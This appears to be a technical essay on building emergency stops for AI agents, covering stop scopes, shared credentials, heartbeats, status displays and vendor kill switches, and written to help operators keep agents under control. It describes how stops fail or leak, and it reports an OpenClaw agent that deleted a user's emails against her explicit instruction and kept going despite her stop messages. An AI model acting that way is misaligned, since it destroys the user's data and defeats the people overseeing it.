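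This is a circuit breaker against wasted spending. For the shop, it would send a warning up to a day after the first duplicates and disable the trigger two days after that, if someone had turned enforcement on. Techzine's *ServiceNow moves beyond control tower to govern and kill enterprise AI*, published ahead of ServiceNow's May 2026 conference, reported that the company also wanted a kill switch that would reach AI systems outside its own platform, and called this technically very challenging.

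### How several stops combine

During an incident, operators often set more than one stop. One person might stop the email agent, someone more senior might then stop the workspace, and 15 minutes later a third person might start lifting stops. The simplest safe rule is that an agent may run only if no stop covers it. Each stop is a separate entry with its own scope, and lifting one removes only that entry.

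| Time | What someone does | Stops in force | Email agent | Price agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:31 | Stops the email agent | Agent | Stopped | May run |
| 9:35 | Stops the workspace | Agent, workspace | Stopped | Stopped |
| 9:40 | Creates a fourteenth agent | Agent, workspace | Stopped | Stopped |
| 9:50 | Lifts the workspace stop | Agent | Stopped | May run |
| 10:20 | Lifts the email agent's stop | None | May run | May run |

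If the third person lifts the email agent's stop at 9:50 instead, the email agent stays stopped because the workspace stop still covers it. Without this rule, a junior operator who only meant to clear the email agent could undo a decision about the whole company. Likewise, lifting the workspace stop at 9:50 doesn't release the email agent, which nobody has repaired yet. "May run" means only that a start command would work, since a reset must not start anything by itself.

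The fourteenth agent inherits the workspace stop, so it can't run until someone lifts the stop. If the platform stops only the thirteen agents that exist at 9:35, it will miss one that a colleague or a program creates five minutes later. It should instead check for a workspace stop whenever any run starts. *Disable agent identities* explains that Microsoft's access policies for a whole tenant work similarly, preventing both existing and new agent identities from authenticating, although people can still create new ones.

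The office software company Notion documents a similar order of precedence. If a workspace's policy forbids custom agents, an administrator can't restart one by re-enabling it. If the workspace has used up its credit, re-enabling an agent clears the administrator's stop but leaves the agent paused, according to Notion's *Update agent status*.

Notion breaks the rule when an agent has already paused because it reached a credit limit or failed too often. It rejects an administrator's request to disable the agent until the administrator resolves whatever caused the pause. Suppose an agent has paused at its credit limit, and the shop has just learned that it was sending customers each other's addresses. The administrator can't disable it until somebody adds credit, which may set it running again. A stop should therefore also take effect on an agent that isn't running.

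Sometimes one agent, such as the one that checks orders for fraud, has to keep working during a workspace stop. Only someone authorized to lift the whole stop should be able to grant that exception, and the exception should not lift any separate stop on the agent itself. Microsoft says its tenant policies can block all agents or allow only specific ones.

### An agent in two workspaces

Suppose the shop shares a delivery-tracking agent with a sister company that has its own workspace, and the shop stops its workspace. If the platform applies the rule to each run, the agent's runs for the shop end and its runs for the sister company continue. This is the right result if the problem lies in the shop's data.

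If the tracking agent itself is faulty, the sister company is still exposed. The shop needs to contact whoever owns the agent, and the owner needs a stop that covers both workspaces. Microsoft has such a control for blueprints, the templates administrators use to create agent identities. The site Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that the command for a blueprint used by several organisations is now "Disable in all tenants". The wording should at least make an administrator think about the other tenants.

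The hard case is a run that serves both companies, such as a nightly job that updates both sets of deliveries. Under the rule, the run ends because one stop covers it, so the sister company also loses its update. Letting the run continue would be worse, because another company's work could then override the shop's workspace stop. The shop can avoid the conflict by having the agent start a separate run for each company.

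### One credential, several agents

Suppose the email agent and the order-confirmation agent use the same key to the mail provider. Revoking the key stops both from sending, because the provider can't tell them apart. Revoking a credential affects everything that uses it, even if the operator meant to stop only one agent.

Agents that share a credential can still be stopped individually. According to Microsoft's *Agent identities*, agents in Microsoft's identity system have no credentials of their own and rely on their blueprint to obtain tokens, which are short-lived passes to other services. Each agent has a separate identity, so Microsoft can refuse tokens to just one. Disabling the blueprint stops all the agents made from it. Deleting the blueprint also deletes those agents, which can be undone only within 30 days, so deletion is a poor choice in a hurry.

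The security company JetStream relies on the same principle. It claims that its kill switch affects only one agent because each agent has its own access rights, as reported in Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*. This can be true only if customers have given each agent its own rights.

Okta, which sells identity software, requires an administrator to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues the tokens. If other agents get their tokens from the same server, disabling it probably stops them too. The faulty agent may still have access afterwards, since Okta warns that existing tokens stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

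The shop can find out which agents depend on each key by revoking a test copy of the key and noting which agents fail. In an emergency, it should normally end the email agent's runs first. It should revoke the shared key only if that doesn't work or if someone may have stolen the key.

### Why regional stops take longer

A stop for one agent may have to reach forty copies of it. A stop for a region has to reach every copy of every agent there, and a global stop has to do the same in every region, each of which may have its own control plane and database. Engineers also have good reason to change one region at a time, so that a mistake doesn't affect them all, but working that way slows a global stop.

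Google's incident report gives unusually exact timings for the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025, which did not involve an AI agent. The fault was in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within its limits. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a check to Service Control, along with a "red button" that could switch the check off. On 12 June, somebody entered a policy with blank fields, which the new check couldn't handle, and Service Control began to crash in every region. The booking company Ventrata copied Google's report in full into its *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

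| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The faulty policy reaches every region |
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers start work on the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They find the cause and start preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout is complete, and smaller regions start to recover first |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | Full recovery in us-central1, one of the larger regions |

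In *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, the engineer Ben Congdon (2025) calls the response fast and adds that an outage on this scale was bound to attract attention quickly. Even so, Google's engineers took about 15 minutes to get an existing button ready and another 15 to roll it out. Customers waited longer, and the timeline in GitLab's *Incident Review* shows the first signs of recovery about 70 minutes after the outage started, half an hour after Google had completed the rollout.

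The fault spread in seconds, but the remedy took a quarter of an hour. A stop sent by the same route as the faulty policy could also spread in seconds, but that route allowed one mistake to take down every region, and Google has since promised to spread such data gradually. A possible compromise is a separate fast channel that can carry only the command to stop. A mistaken command would still halt every agent, but nobody could use the channel to send out a faulty policy.

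Google also promised that Service Control would "fail open", meaning that requests go through when a check isn't working. This is sensible for usage limits but would be dangerous for an emergency stop, because a stopped agent could start again whenever the software enforcing the stop crashed.

The delay in us-central1 happened because the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. They didn't wait a random, increasing time before each retry, which is the usual precaution, so engineers had to limit how many could start at a time. Agents could cause the same kind of overload if every waiting trigger fires at once when someone lifts a workspace or regional stop, so it's safer to release the triggers in batches.

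Sometimes a stop command can't reach a region. On 20 October 2026, one of the zones in Google's London region lost power. Google Cloud reported that jobs there on Dataflow, a data-processing service, didn't respond to cancellation requests until the zone came back. Those jobs could do no harm without power, but if a network fault had cut off the zone instead, they could have kept running with nobody able to cancel them. Agents that end their runs when they lose contact with the control plane avoid this problem.

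### One faulty agent among thirteen

MuleSoft advertises its product as a way to stop a rogue agent without taking down "the twelve agents running correctly alongside it". To do that, the operator must know which agent is rogue, but often they have only a customer complaint and a suspicion.

The operator can stop all thirteen agents, check them and release the healthy ones, or stop only the suspect and stop the rest if the harm continues. Suppose checking the agents and releasing the twelve healthy ones takes 20 minutes, and each minute a healthy agent is idle costs the shop $1. Stopping all thirteen then costs 12 × 20 × $1 = $240. If the operator stops only the suspect, they need five minutes to see whether the harm ends.

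A correct guess saves the $240. After a wrong guess, the operator has to make the wide stop anyway and has also allowed five more minutes of harm. So it is better to start with the suspect when

chance of being right × cost of a wide stop > chance of being wrong × harm during the wait

The next table applies this to the email agent and the price agent, for an operator who is 80% sure of having identified the right agent. The costs are invented and exclude the few minutes of work lost when the operator stops the wrong one.

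| | Duplicate emails | Wrong prices |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per minute | $2 | $600 |
| Extra harm after a wrong guess | $10 | $3,000 |
| Expected cost of stopping the suspect first | 0.2 × (10 + 240) = $50 | 0.2 × (3,000 + 240) = $648 |
| Cost of stopping all thirteen first | $240 | $240 |
| Certainty needed to stop the suspect first | 4% | 93% |

With duplicate emails, stopping one of the thirteen agents at random is slightly better than stopping everything, even though the guess is right only about 8% of the time. With wrong prices, the operator should stop everything unless they are nearly certain which agent is at fault.

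A wide stop is also better when the operator can't see quickly whether a narrow one has worked. AISI noticed its agents' traffic only after three days, so its staff could hardly have stopped one test and watched for a change, and they stopped all the related tests. A narrow stop is better when the healthy agents do work that others depend on. If one of the twelve agents checks orders for fraud, stopping it may do more harm than the duplicates, and an operator who stops everything needs to be able to exempt it.

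A scope between the two is often cheaper than either, because only some of the shop's agents can do the kind of harm the operator is seeing. If four of the thirteen can send email, stopping those four idles three healthy agents, which costs at most $60 over the same 20 minutes. If two can change prices, stopping both costs $20, compared with $240 or $648. The operator can choose which agents to stop based on the harm, without guessing which one is at fault. This needs an up-to-date record of each agent's permissions and a way to select agents by them. If the record omits an agent that can change prices, that agent will keep running, so the operator still has to watch the catalogue after the stop and be ready to widen the stop.

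## What status indicators must show

When an agent has been setting wrong prices, operators can check whether a stop worked by watching the catalogue, because anyone can look up a price. For most other things agents do, operators depend on the control plane's display. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from five countries ask organisations to establish ongoing visibility of their agents. In an emergency, that means operators can answer five questions at a glance.

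| Question | What the shop's display might show for the email agent |
|---|---|
| What is running? | 40 runs in two regions |
| Under whose authority? | Started by the new-ticket trigger, sends from the support mailbox, owned by the support manager |
| At what scope? | A stop here ends all 40 runs and holds up the returns workflow |
| What is it doing? | Replied to ticket 4417 three seconds ago, the fifth reply to that address today |
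| Has the stop worked? | Ordered at 9:31:00, 38 of 40 runs ended, two not confirmed |

The authority line has to name the person responsible for the agent and the account it acts through. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends making named people or groups responsible for higher-risk agents and giving each agent a separate identity, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The consultant Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that, with separate identities, if something odd happens at 2am, staff can tell which agent did it and switch off that one.

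The status indicator should show what the agent is doing based on the record of its tool calls, which ordinary software keeps. The model's own summary is less reliable. A model that has just sent five duplicate apologies might well describe its work as "clearing the ticket backlog".

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The last question caused trouble in control rooms long before there were AI agents. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system but failed to close when the pressure fell, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the light, believed the valve was closed and didn't heed other signs. The leak went on for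 over two hours.

The light doesn't explain the whole accident. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling, and the inquiry concluded that if they had left it running, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. Other investigations therefore blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the operators could have kept the accident small, but thought this didn't explain the fundamental causes.

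The plant had added the light after the same kind of valve failure a year earlier, according to the President's Commission. But the light showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. Software designers can easily make the same mistake, because the control plane already has a record of sending a stop command, while confirming that forty runs have ended requires a report from each one.

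The operators did have other evidence. The pipe behind the valve was hot, and the plant's procedures required them to close a backup valve when the pipe's temperature passed 130°F. But the pipe had been well above that for weeks, and nobody had closed the backup valve. A second source of evidence is useful only if its normal readings differ from its readings in an emergency. If three other systems send mail from the support mailbox all day, the support manager can learn very little from that mailbox's traffic after a stop.

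When an operator presses the stop button, the agent's display should show "stop requested" or "stopping", and change to "stopped" only after there is evidence from the system running the agent that it has halted.

### Six states and the evidence for each

| State | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The run can take actions | A recent signal from the run |
| Stopping | Someone has ordered a stop, and its deadline hasn't passed | The order, with its time, scope and sender |
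| Stopped | The run and everything it started can take no new action, and only a reset can change that | The processes have ended, the queues hold no work from the run, and other systems refuse its credentials and the platform refuses new starts |
| Paused | The run takes no new actions but keeps its state | Confirmation that the run has halted, and the name of the person, timer or event that can resume it |
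| Stop failed | The deadline has passed, and the run or something it started is still active | A signal or an action after the deadline, or an error from a machine that couldn't carry out the order |
| Unknown | Nothing recent shows whether the run is active | The time of the last signal |

The label "stopped" means only that the agent is taking no new actions. A payment it has already sent may take days to settle, and showing "stopping" all that time would hide that the agent itself is harmless. The display can show a separate count of these unfinished actions next to the label.

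When the deadline for a stop passes without confirmation, the status should change to "stop failed" or "unknown". Suppose the deadline is 20 seconds. If the run is still sending signals after that, the stop has failed. If there has been no signal and no confirmation, the state is unknown. In both cases the operator should use the backup, such as revoking credentials. If the state is unknown, the operator should also check for new activity in the systems the run can reach.

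Pressing the same stop button again may do nothing. Temporal is software that runs long jobs and retries failed steps. According to its *Activity Execution* page, each step can receive only one cancellation request, and the step's code may accept the request or catch it and carry on working. The "stop failed" label should therefore come with a different, stronger control.

A "stopping" status needs a deadline, because without one even a truthful display can leave an operator stuck. Kubernetes, which runs programs on large groups of machines, keeps a deleted program on its list until the program's machine has cleaned up and sent a final request. In a bug report to Red Hat (2017), a user complained that a deleted program had shown as "Terminating" for at least 20 minutes. An engineer replied that in this situation the final request never comes. Earlier versions removed such entries after a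 while anyway. The developers had dropped that behavior, probably rightly, since an entry could disappear while its program was still running. But after 20 minutes the status should change to "unknown", because "Terminating" suggests that the operator should keep waiting when they need to act.

Status indicators are clearer when they show both whether an agent may start new runs and how many of its existing runs are active. One label per agent isn't enough. On ServiceNow, for example, an agent can be off while some of its old executions are stuck at "In Progress".

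When a row sums up many runs, it should show the worst state among them. If 38 of the email agent's 40 runs have stopped and the state of the other two is unknown, the row should read "Unknown: 2 of 40". A row that reads "95% stopped" is equally accurate, but a tired operator may take it as good news.

### Heartbeats

Most displays use heartbeats, which are regular signals from the run or the machine it works on, to check that a run is alive. Suppose each run sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the display stops showing "running" after three misses. If a run crashes just after a heartbeat, it misses the ones due about 10, 20 and 30 seconds later, so the display is wrong for about 30 seconds. If it crashes just before a heartbeat is due, the display is wrong for about 20 seconds. Network delays and the screen's refresh rate add a little more time.

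That error is fairly harmless, because the worst the operator can do is try to stop a run that has already ended. Showing "stopped" for an agent that is still running is dangerous. Heartbeats also go missing when the network fails between the agent and the control plane, and the agent may still be able to reach everything else. If the label changed to "stopped" after three missed heartbeats, the price agent could go on writing 120 wrong prices a minute while its operator believed it had stopped. The label must therefore show "unknown" when heartbeats are missing.

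Kubernetes applies this rule to machines. According to *Node Status*, a machine's "Ready" status is true, false or unknown, and it becomes unknown when the controller has received no report for 50 seconds (the default). Machines report every 10 seconds by default, according to the guide *Kubernetes reliability*, so the status becomes unknown after about five missed reports.

A shorter interval makes the display more current. With a heartbeat every two seconds and three misses allowed, the display is wrong for about six seconds at most. But a network delay of a few seconds will then mark healthy runs as "unknown", and operators who see that every day will stop taking it seriously. A platform with 10,000 runs also has to process 5,000 heartbeats a second instead of 1,000. The shorter interval may be worthwhile for the price agent, but probably isn't for the email agent.

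A status display should show the time of the last heartbeat and the time of the last action separately, because a heartbeat shows that a process is alive, but not that it is doing anything useful. If a background timer sends the heartbeats, they will keep arriving even when the agent is making no progress. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* recommends thinking about heartbeats in terms of progress, not time, and each heartbeat can include details of the work done so far. Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* warns that long jobs without heartbeats may appear alive when they are stuck.

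Assuming that a silent step has stopped can also start a second copy of it. When a step misses its heartbeat deadline, Temporal marks it as failed and, if the retry settings allow, starts it again. A reply in the Temporal forum thread *Activity don’t have retry and task is failed inside heartbeat period* points out that the timeout doesn't stop the original. The original may keep running, and when it tries to report its result, the server returns an error saying it can't find the step. If the step pays refunds, both copies may now be paying them, and the service no longer has a record of the first.

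Heartbeats can also delay the stop itself. In Temporal, a cancellation reaches a step only in reply to a heartbeat, so a step that sends no heartbeats can't receive a cancellation. To reduce traffic, the software holds heartbeats back, usually for 80% of the heartbeat timeout. In *Problems cancelling a running activity from parent workflow*, the forum user stuartccng reported that a cancellation took around 16 seconds to reach a step that sent a heartbeat every two seconds and had a 20-second timeout. A reply confirmed this behavior and mentioned plans to deliver cancellations immediately, but the current documentation still describes the delay. With a 30-second timeout, the wait could be 24 seconds, in which the price agent could produce 48 wrong prices. The indicator should show "stopping" throughout that wait, even if the operator presses the button again.

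### What can continue behind a "stopped" label

Suppose the refund agent in the shop's returns workflow, where the average refund is $60, has begun paying some customers twice. An operator orders a stop at 14:00:00, and the agent's process ends six seconds later. A display that changes to "stopped" at 14:00:06 is right about the process, but four other things are still in place.

| Still in place at 14:00:06 | What it can do | What ends it | Refunds at risk |
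|---|---|---|---|
| An in-flight action: one refund already sent to the payment company, which hasn't answered | Complete | The payment company, if it's not too late | 1 ($60) |
| A child agent, which the refund agent started to work through a list of 12 refunds | Pay one every 15 seconds until 14:03 | A stop that also covers child agents | 12 ($720) |
| Queued jobs: 30 refunds due to go out at 18:00 | Start four hours later, on another machine | Emptying or blocking the queue | 30 ($1,800) |
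| An access token issued at 13:40 and valid for an hour | Let any program that holds it make payments until 14:40 | Revoking it, or waiting | No fixed number |

The label could therefore read "stopped" while 43 refunds worth $2,580 went out. A stop that deals with all four looks like this:

| Time | Event | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The operator orders the stop | Stopping, 43 refunds open |
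| 14:00:06 | The refund agent's process ends | Stopping, 43 refunds open |
| 14:00:15 | The child agent pays a refund | Stopping, 42 refunds open |
| 14:00:20 | The child agent ends, with 11 refunds unpaid | Stopping, 31 refunds open |
| 14:00:50 | The platform empties the queue | Stopping, 1 refund open |
| 14:01:00 | The payment company refuses the revoked token | Stopped, 1 refund open |
| 14:20:00 | The payment company confirms that the in-flight refund went through | Stopped, none open |

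Only two refunds, worth $120, go out after the order. The operator also sees at once that the agent has left other work behind, because the count stays at 43 when the agent's process ends.

The in-flight refund is the one item that no stop at the shop can control. An opinion piece in Gulf News uses a similar hypothetical payment and notes that the business would have to find out whether it was pending, completed or still possible to stop. If no reply arrives, the payment company may still have paid the customer and the reply may have been lost, so the display should show the refund as open until someone has checked. Sending it again before then could pay the customer a third time.

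Operators can easily miss child agents because the stop goes to the parent. In Temporal, a cancellation often passes from a workflow to its steps, but developers can prevent that. A workflow can also finish without waiting for a step to accept the cancellation, so the step may still be working after the workflow ends. The display needs to list each child agent on its own line, under the agent that started it.

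Queued jobs can wait until everyone has forgotten them. By default, Temporal doesn't limit how long a task can wait in a queue for a machine to pick it up. If the shop stops its refund agent on Friday and repairs the queue's machines on Monday morning, the queued refunds may go out then.

Access tokens outlast the agent because the service that issued them usually isn't involved when someone uses them. Okta's kill switch, for example, blocks only new tokens. After an operator uses it, a display could truthfully show "no new access" and the time when the last token still in use expires, here 14:40. Even a revoked token may still work, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time. The best way for the shop to find out is to send the payment company a harmless request with the revoked token, such as a request for the account balance, and see whether it's refused.

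Gulf News also warns that a quiet dashboard could lead operators to think the problem has ended while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions. In the refund example, the dashboard could have been quiet for almost four hours before the 18:00 refunds.

### Cutting the network and the link to the model

An operator who can't list everything an agent has started may prefer to cut the agent off. In interim advice on autonomous agents published on 20 August 2026, the NCSC said organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent's activity immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. Turner reports that, besides stopping the agent's process, organisations may need controls that quickly restrict its network access and interrupt its communication with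 the model.

If an operator cuts the link to the model, any program the refund agent wrote earlier keeps running, as it does under MuleSoft's quarantine. Cutting the network stops both the agent and that program from reaching the payment company. It also cuts off any child agent in the same sandbox, the closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. Neither cut affects the in-flight refund, and queued refunds on other machines will still go out at 18:00.

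How an operator makes these cuts depends on how much network access the agent started with. Heaton lists the four levels in the NCSC's advice.

| Level | What the agent can reach | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | A block on all its traffic, which someone has to build beforehand |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | Clearing the list, which may include the model |
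| 3 | Only the model's service | Closing one connection, which makes both cuts |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, where the model also runs | Stopping the model or the whole sandbox |

The last column is an inference from Heaton's descriptions. The refund agent has to reach a payment company, so it can't be above level 2. A level 4 agent is the safest in most respects, but it has no outside connection to close, so its operator depends entirely on a stop inside the sandbox.

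If heartbeats travel over the same connection as the agent's other traffic, cutting the network stops them too, and every run turns to "unknown" just when the operator wants to know whether the cut worked. The designer can keep a separate path for heartbeats or use evidence from outside the agent. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to analyse agents' transcripts together with access logs, proxy activity and network traffic, in near real time. The control plane's own record shows only that it sent the command to cut the connection. But if the log of the proxy that carries the agent's traffic shows that it has refused every request since 14:00:30, the operator knows the cut is holding, even if the agent is still trying to connect.

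### Reading the display in a hurry

Someone who has just been woken up has to be able to read all of this. The Three Mile Island inquiry is also useful here, though it concerns one accident in one control room, where nobody was supervising software.

Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The designers had foreseen this danger but never resolved it. A shift supervisor testified that even on a normal day, there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. If each of the email agent's forty runs raises its own alert, the support manager faces a similar problem. One alert covering all forty runs is easier to act on. A warning that has been on for a month should lead to a repair or come off the screen.

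Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and operators testified that a maintenance tag had covered the light for another valve. A web page has the same problems when a state appears only after scrolling or a chat window covers the open-action count. Several instruments also went off their scales during the accident. A counter that stops at "99+" has the same defect, because it looks the same at 100 duplicates and at 10,000.

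The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind events, then jammed. Old information does the most damage when it looks current, so an indicator should show the age of each state next to it. "Updated 4 seconds ago" is better than "updated 9:31:12", which the reader has to compare with a clock. The browser itself should count the seconds, because otherwise a page that has lost its connection will keep showing "updated 4 seconds ago".

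Colour helps people find a problem quickly, but each indicator should also name the state in words. Some operators can't tell red from green, and red could mean either that an agent has stopped or that it is out of control. "Stopped" and "stop failed" should look different even in a black-and-white screenshot, which is how a manager may first see them.

A scrolling list of actions is nearly useless for fast agents. Problems can be harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to earlier NCSC guidance summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The price agent's operator needs a rate and a total, such as "two changes a second, 680 since 9:00", and perhaps the last three changes as a sample.

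Operators often aren't looking at the display when trouble starts, so the alert has to give them some of the same information. Okta tells administrators who need a near-real-time response to set up their own monitoring alerts. A useful alert includes the agent, the run, the last action and the current state. If an automatic stop should have triggered, the alert should also show whether it did. In September 2026, this was unclear to OpenAI's staff.

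The alert should also link to the stop control with the affected run already selected, so that the operator doesn't have to find it among forty. The link should open the control without triggering it. Heaton notes that merely fetching a web page can set off actions at the other end, and mail filters and chat programs often fetch links to check or preview them. If opening the link stopped the run, these programs could halt a healthy agent before anyone had read the alert. The page should also show the state at the time it is opened, because by then the run may have ended and another may be causing the problem.

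## One-click stops: where the control sits and who may use it

A one-click stop takes one deliberate action (a click, tap or key press) from the screen the operator already has open, and the system then carries out the stop without asking for anything else. The definition needs to be this strict because almost any stop takes one click if the vendor counts only the last one. Getting to the control can take far longer than pressing it, unless an alert opens the control with the right run already selected.

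By this definition, the same stop can be one click for one person but not for another. The support manager probably has the ticket system open, while a colleague on call at 2am has only a phone's lock screen. A stop button in the agent platform's console is more than one click away for both.

### The steps before the click

Before operators can press a stop button, they may have to find the agent, sign in, pass a second login check (such as a code on their phone) and get permission. The table compares two routes to stopping the price agent. The times are invented and given in seconds.

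| Step | Button on the current screen | Three menus deep, behind a fresh login |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the console | – | 5 |
| Entering a password | – | 10 |
| Passing the second login check | – | 20 |
| Going through three menus | – | 12 |
| Finding the agent in a list | – | 8 |
| Checking what the button will stop | 3 | 3 |
| Pressing it | 2 | 2 |
| **Reach time** | **5** | **60** |
| **Wrong prices in that time** | **10** | **120** |

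Opening the console and signing in take 35 of the 60 seconds, so even perfect menus would save only 20.

The table leaves out the time it takes to get permission, because that depends on another person. If the operator's account can view agents but not stop them, and a manager takes five minutes to answer the phone, reach time rises to six minutes and the number of wrong prices rises to 720.

An average reach time can also hide occasional long delays. Suppose operators normally reach the control in one minute, but one login in ten goes wrong, because a phone is flat or a password has expired, and this adds ten minutes. The average is then two minutes, but one operator in ten takes eleven.

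A company needs login checks to keep intruders out of the console, but it can make them less strict for a stop than for any other action. A session too old to change an agent's settings could still accept a stop. Someone misusing an unattended screen could then halt an agent, but couldn't start one or read customers' data. The console would require a full login for the reset, when there is usually more time.

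### Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found that she could reach her AI agent from her phone but couldn't stop it, according to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026). She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps.

Willison (2026) reproduces her own account. She had told the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software summarises the older part of a long conversation to make room. Her instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails.

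Between 6:00 and 6:03 PM, Yue sent the agent four messages. The first asked what it was doing, and the other three told it to stop, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued, and she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise offers little assurance because the model had already lost one instruction.

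According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails and ignored Yue's commands. More likely, OpenClaw never treated her messages as commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the days after the incident, shows that the software had until then compared each incoming message with six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. If the whole message was one of these words, the software aborted the run without involving the model. "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't match because it contained a second word. Unless Yue had a different version, "stop" alone would probably have ended the run.

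OpenClaw lengthened the list within about two days. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) announced the new version alongside the news about Yue's inbox. The software now also accepts punctuation after a stop phrase and recognises stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). The next table compares the old list with the current one in OpenClaw's *FAQ*.

| Whole message | Stopped the run before the change | On the current list |
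|---|---|---|
| "stop" | Yes | Yes |
| "stop!" | Probably not | Yes |
| "do not do that" | No | Yes |
| "stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| "stop openclaw" | No | Yes |
| "wait" | Yes | No |
| "stop deleting my email" | No | No |

The third, fourth and fifth phrases are Yue's own, so the developers presumably worked from her screenshot. The change will help the next person who panics and types the same words, but not someone who types "stop deleting my email", which is at least as natural. The developers can't match every message containing "stop", because "stop the gym newsletter" is a normal task for an email agent.

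Messages that aren't on the list go to the model. By default, OpenClaw now uses them to steer the run when the model next takes a turn, which it calls the "model boundary". Users can choose to have messages wait until the run ends, which suits extra tasks but is a terrible setting for urgent messages such as "please don't delete that". In a third mode, any new message aborts the current run and starts another. That is closer to an emergency stop, but the agent keeps working in the new run, and the message that starts it may not make clear what went wrong.

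### What acts on the stop

Yue's messages depended on the model to take effect, while killing the processes depended only on the computer's operating system. Most other stop controls fall between these two, and some buttons only send a message to another program.

Slack, the workplace chat service, can show a stop button while an agent is working in a conversation. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped*, clicking it sends a notification to the app that runs the agent. The app's developer has to write the code that ends the work, confirms this to the user and changes the status. If the developer hasn't signed up for the notification, the user sees a loading indicator that they can't click, which at least doesn't suggest that they can stop the agent. If the developer has signed up but hasn't written code to handle the notification, the user sees a stop button, but clicking it doesn't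 stop the agent.

In OpenClaw's terminal interface, pressing Escape cancels the active run, according to All Things How. Escape also interrupts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An interrupt key is about as quick as a stop can be, but only for someone who has the agent's window in front of them. Yue's agent was on a Mac mini out of her reach, so she would have had to run there to press the key.

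| Control | What carries out the stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat message | The model | The model reads it too late or doesn't comply |
| Stop phrase or /stop command in OpenClaw | Software between the chat and the model | The wording doesn't match, or the sender isn't on the approved list |
| Stop button in Slack | The app developer's code | The developer hasn't written it, or the app has crashed |
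| Escape in a terminal | The program in that window | The operator is somewhere else |
| Killing the processes | The operating system | The operator can't get to the machine |

Other designers could copy some features of OpenClaw's /stop command. It aborts the run, clears queued messages, stops any child agents that the run started and reports how many it stopped. But background programs can outlive the run, and OpenClaw's documented method for ending one is to ask the agent to kill it, which leaves the user depending on the model again. All Things How warns that people confuse /stop with the command that shuts down the Gateway, OpenClaw's central process.

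### Okta's three steps and CrowdStrike's new switch

Companies that run many agents usually want to stop them from an administrator's console. Okta's kill switch takes three separate manual steps and has no automatic trigger, although Okta plans to add one. If an administrator already has the console open and each step takes 15 seconds, the stop takes 45 seconds, and the price agent could write 90 wrong prices in that time.

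The greater risk is that an administrator completes only some of the steps. Okta says the agent can't obtain new tokens once all three are complete, so an administrator who is interrupted after the second may leave it able to obtain more. Okta advises customers to keep written instructions for the procedure. A single button that carried out all three steps and showed which had succeeded would be better, and a customer could probably build one.

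On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced a control closer to a single button, the AI Kill Switch, at its European conference (CrowdStrike, 2026). It is part of Falcon Guardian, which monitors the agents inside a company. When an authorised administrator triggers it, the product stops the agent, blocks it from restarting on the chosen machine or group of machines, cuts its access to the company network and records each action.

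The announcement overstates how much of this works now. It promises to terminate an agent "at its root, where it runs", but also says that the software stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The endpoint is the laptop or server where the agent runs. DQ Channels confirms that CrowdStrike plans to add endpoint termination next.

At launch, then, an agent on an employee's laptop might lose its connections while its process kept running. This would probably protect a remote mailbox if the agent could reach it only through the company network, but it would not protect files on the laptop. The block on restarting also covers only the machines the administrator has chosen, so a copy could start on another.

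TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* names half a dozen rivals to CrowdStrike's product, including one from Trust3 AI that can also trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, was therefore wrong to say, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*, that builders of AI agents "never had the off button, and now they do".

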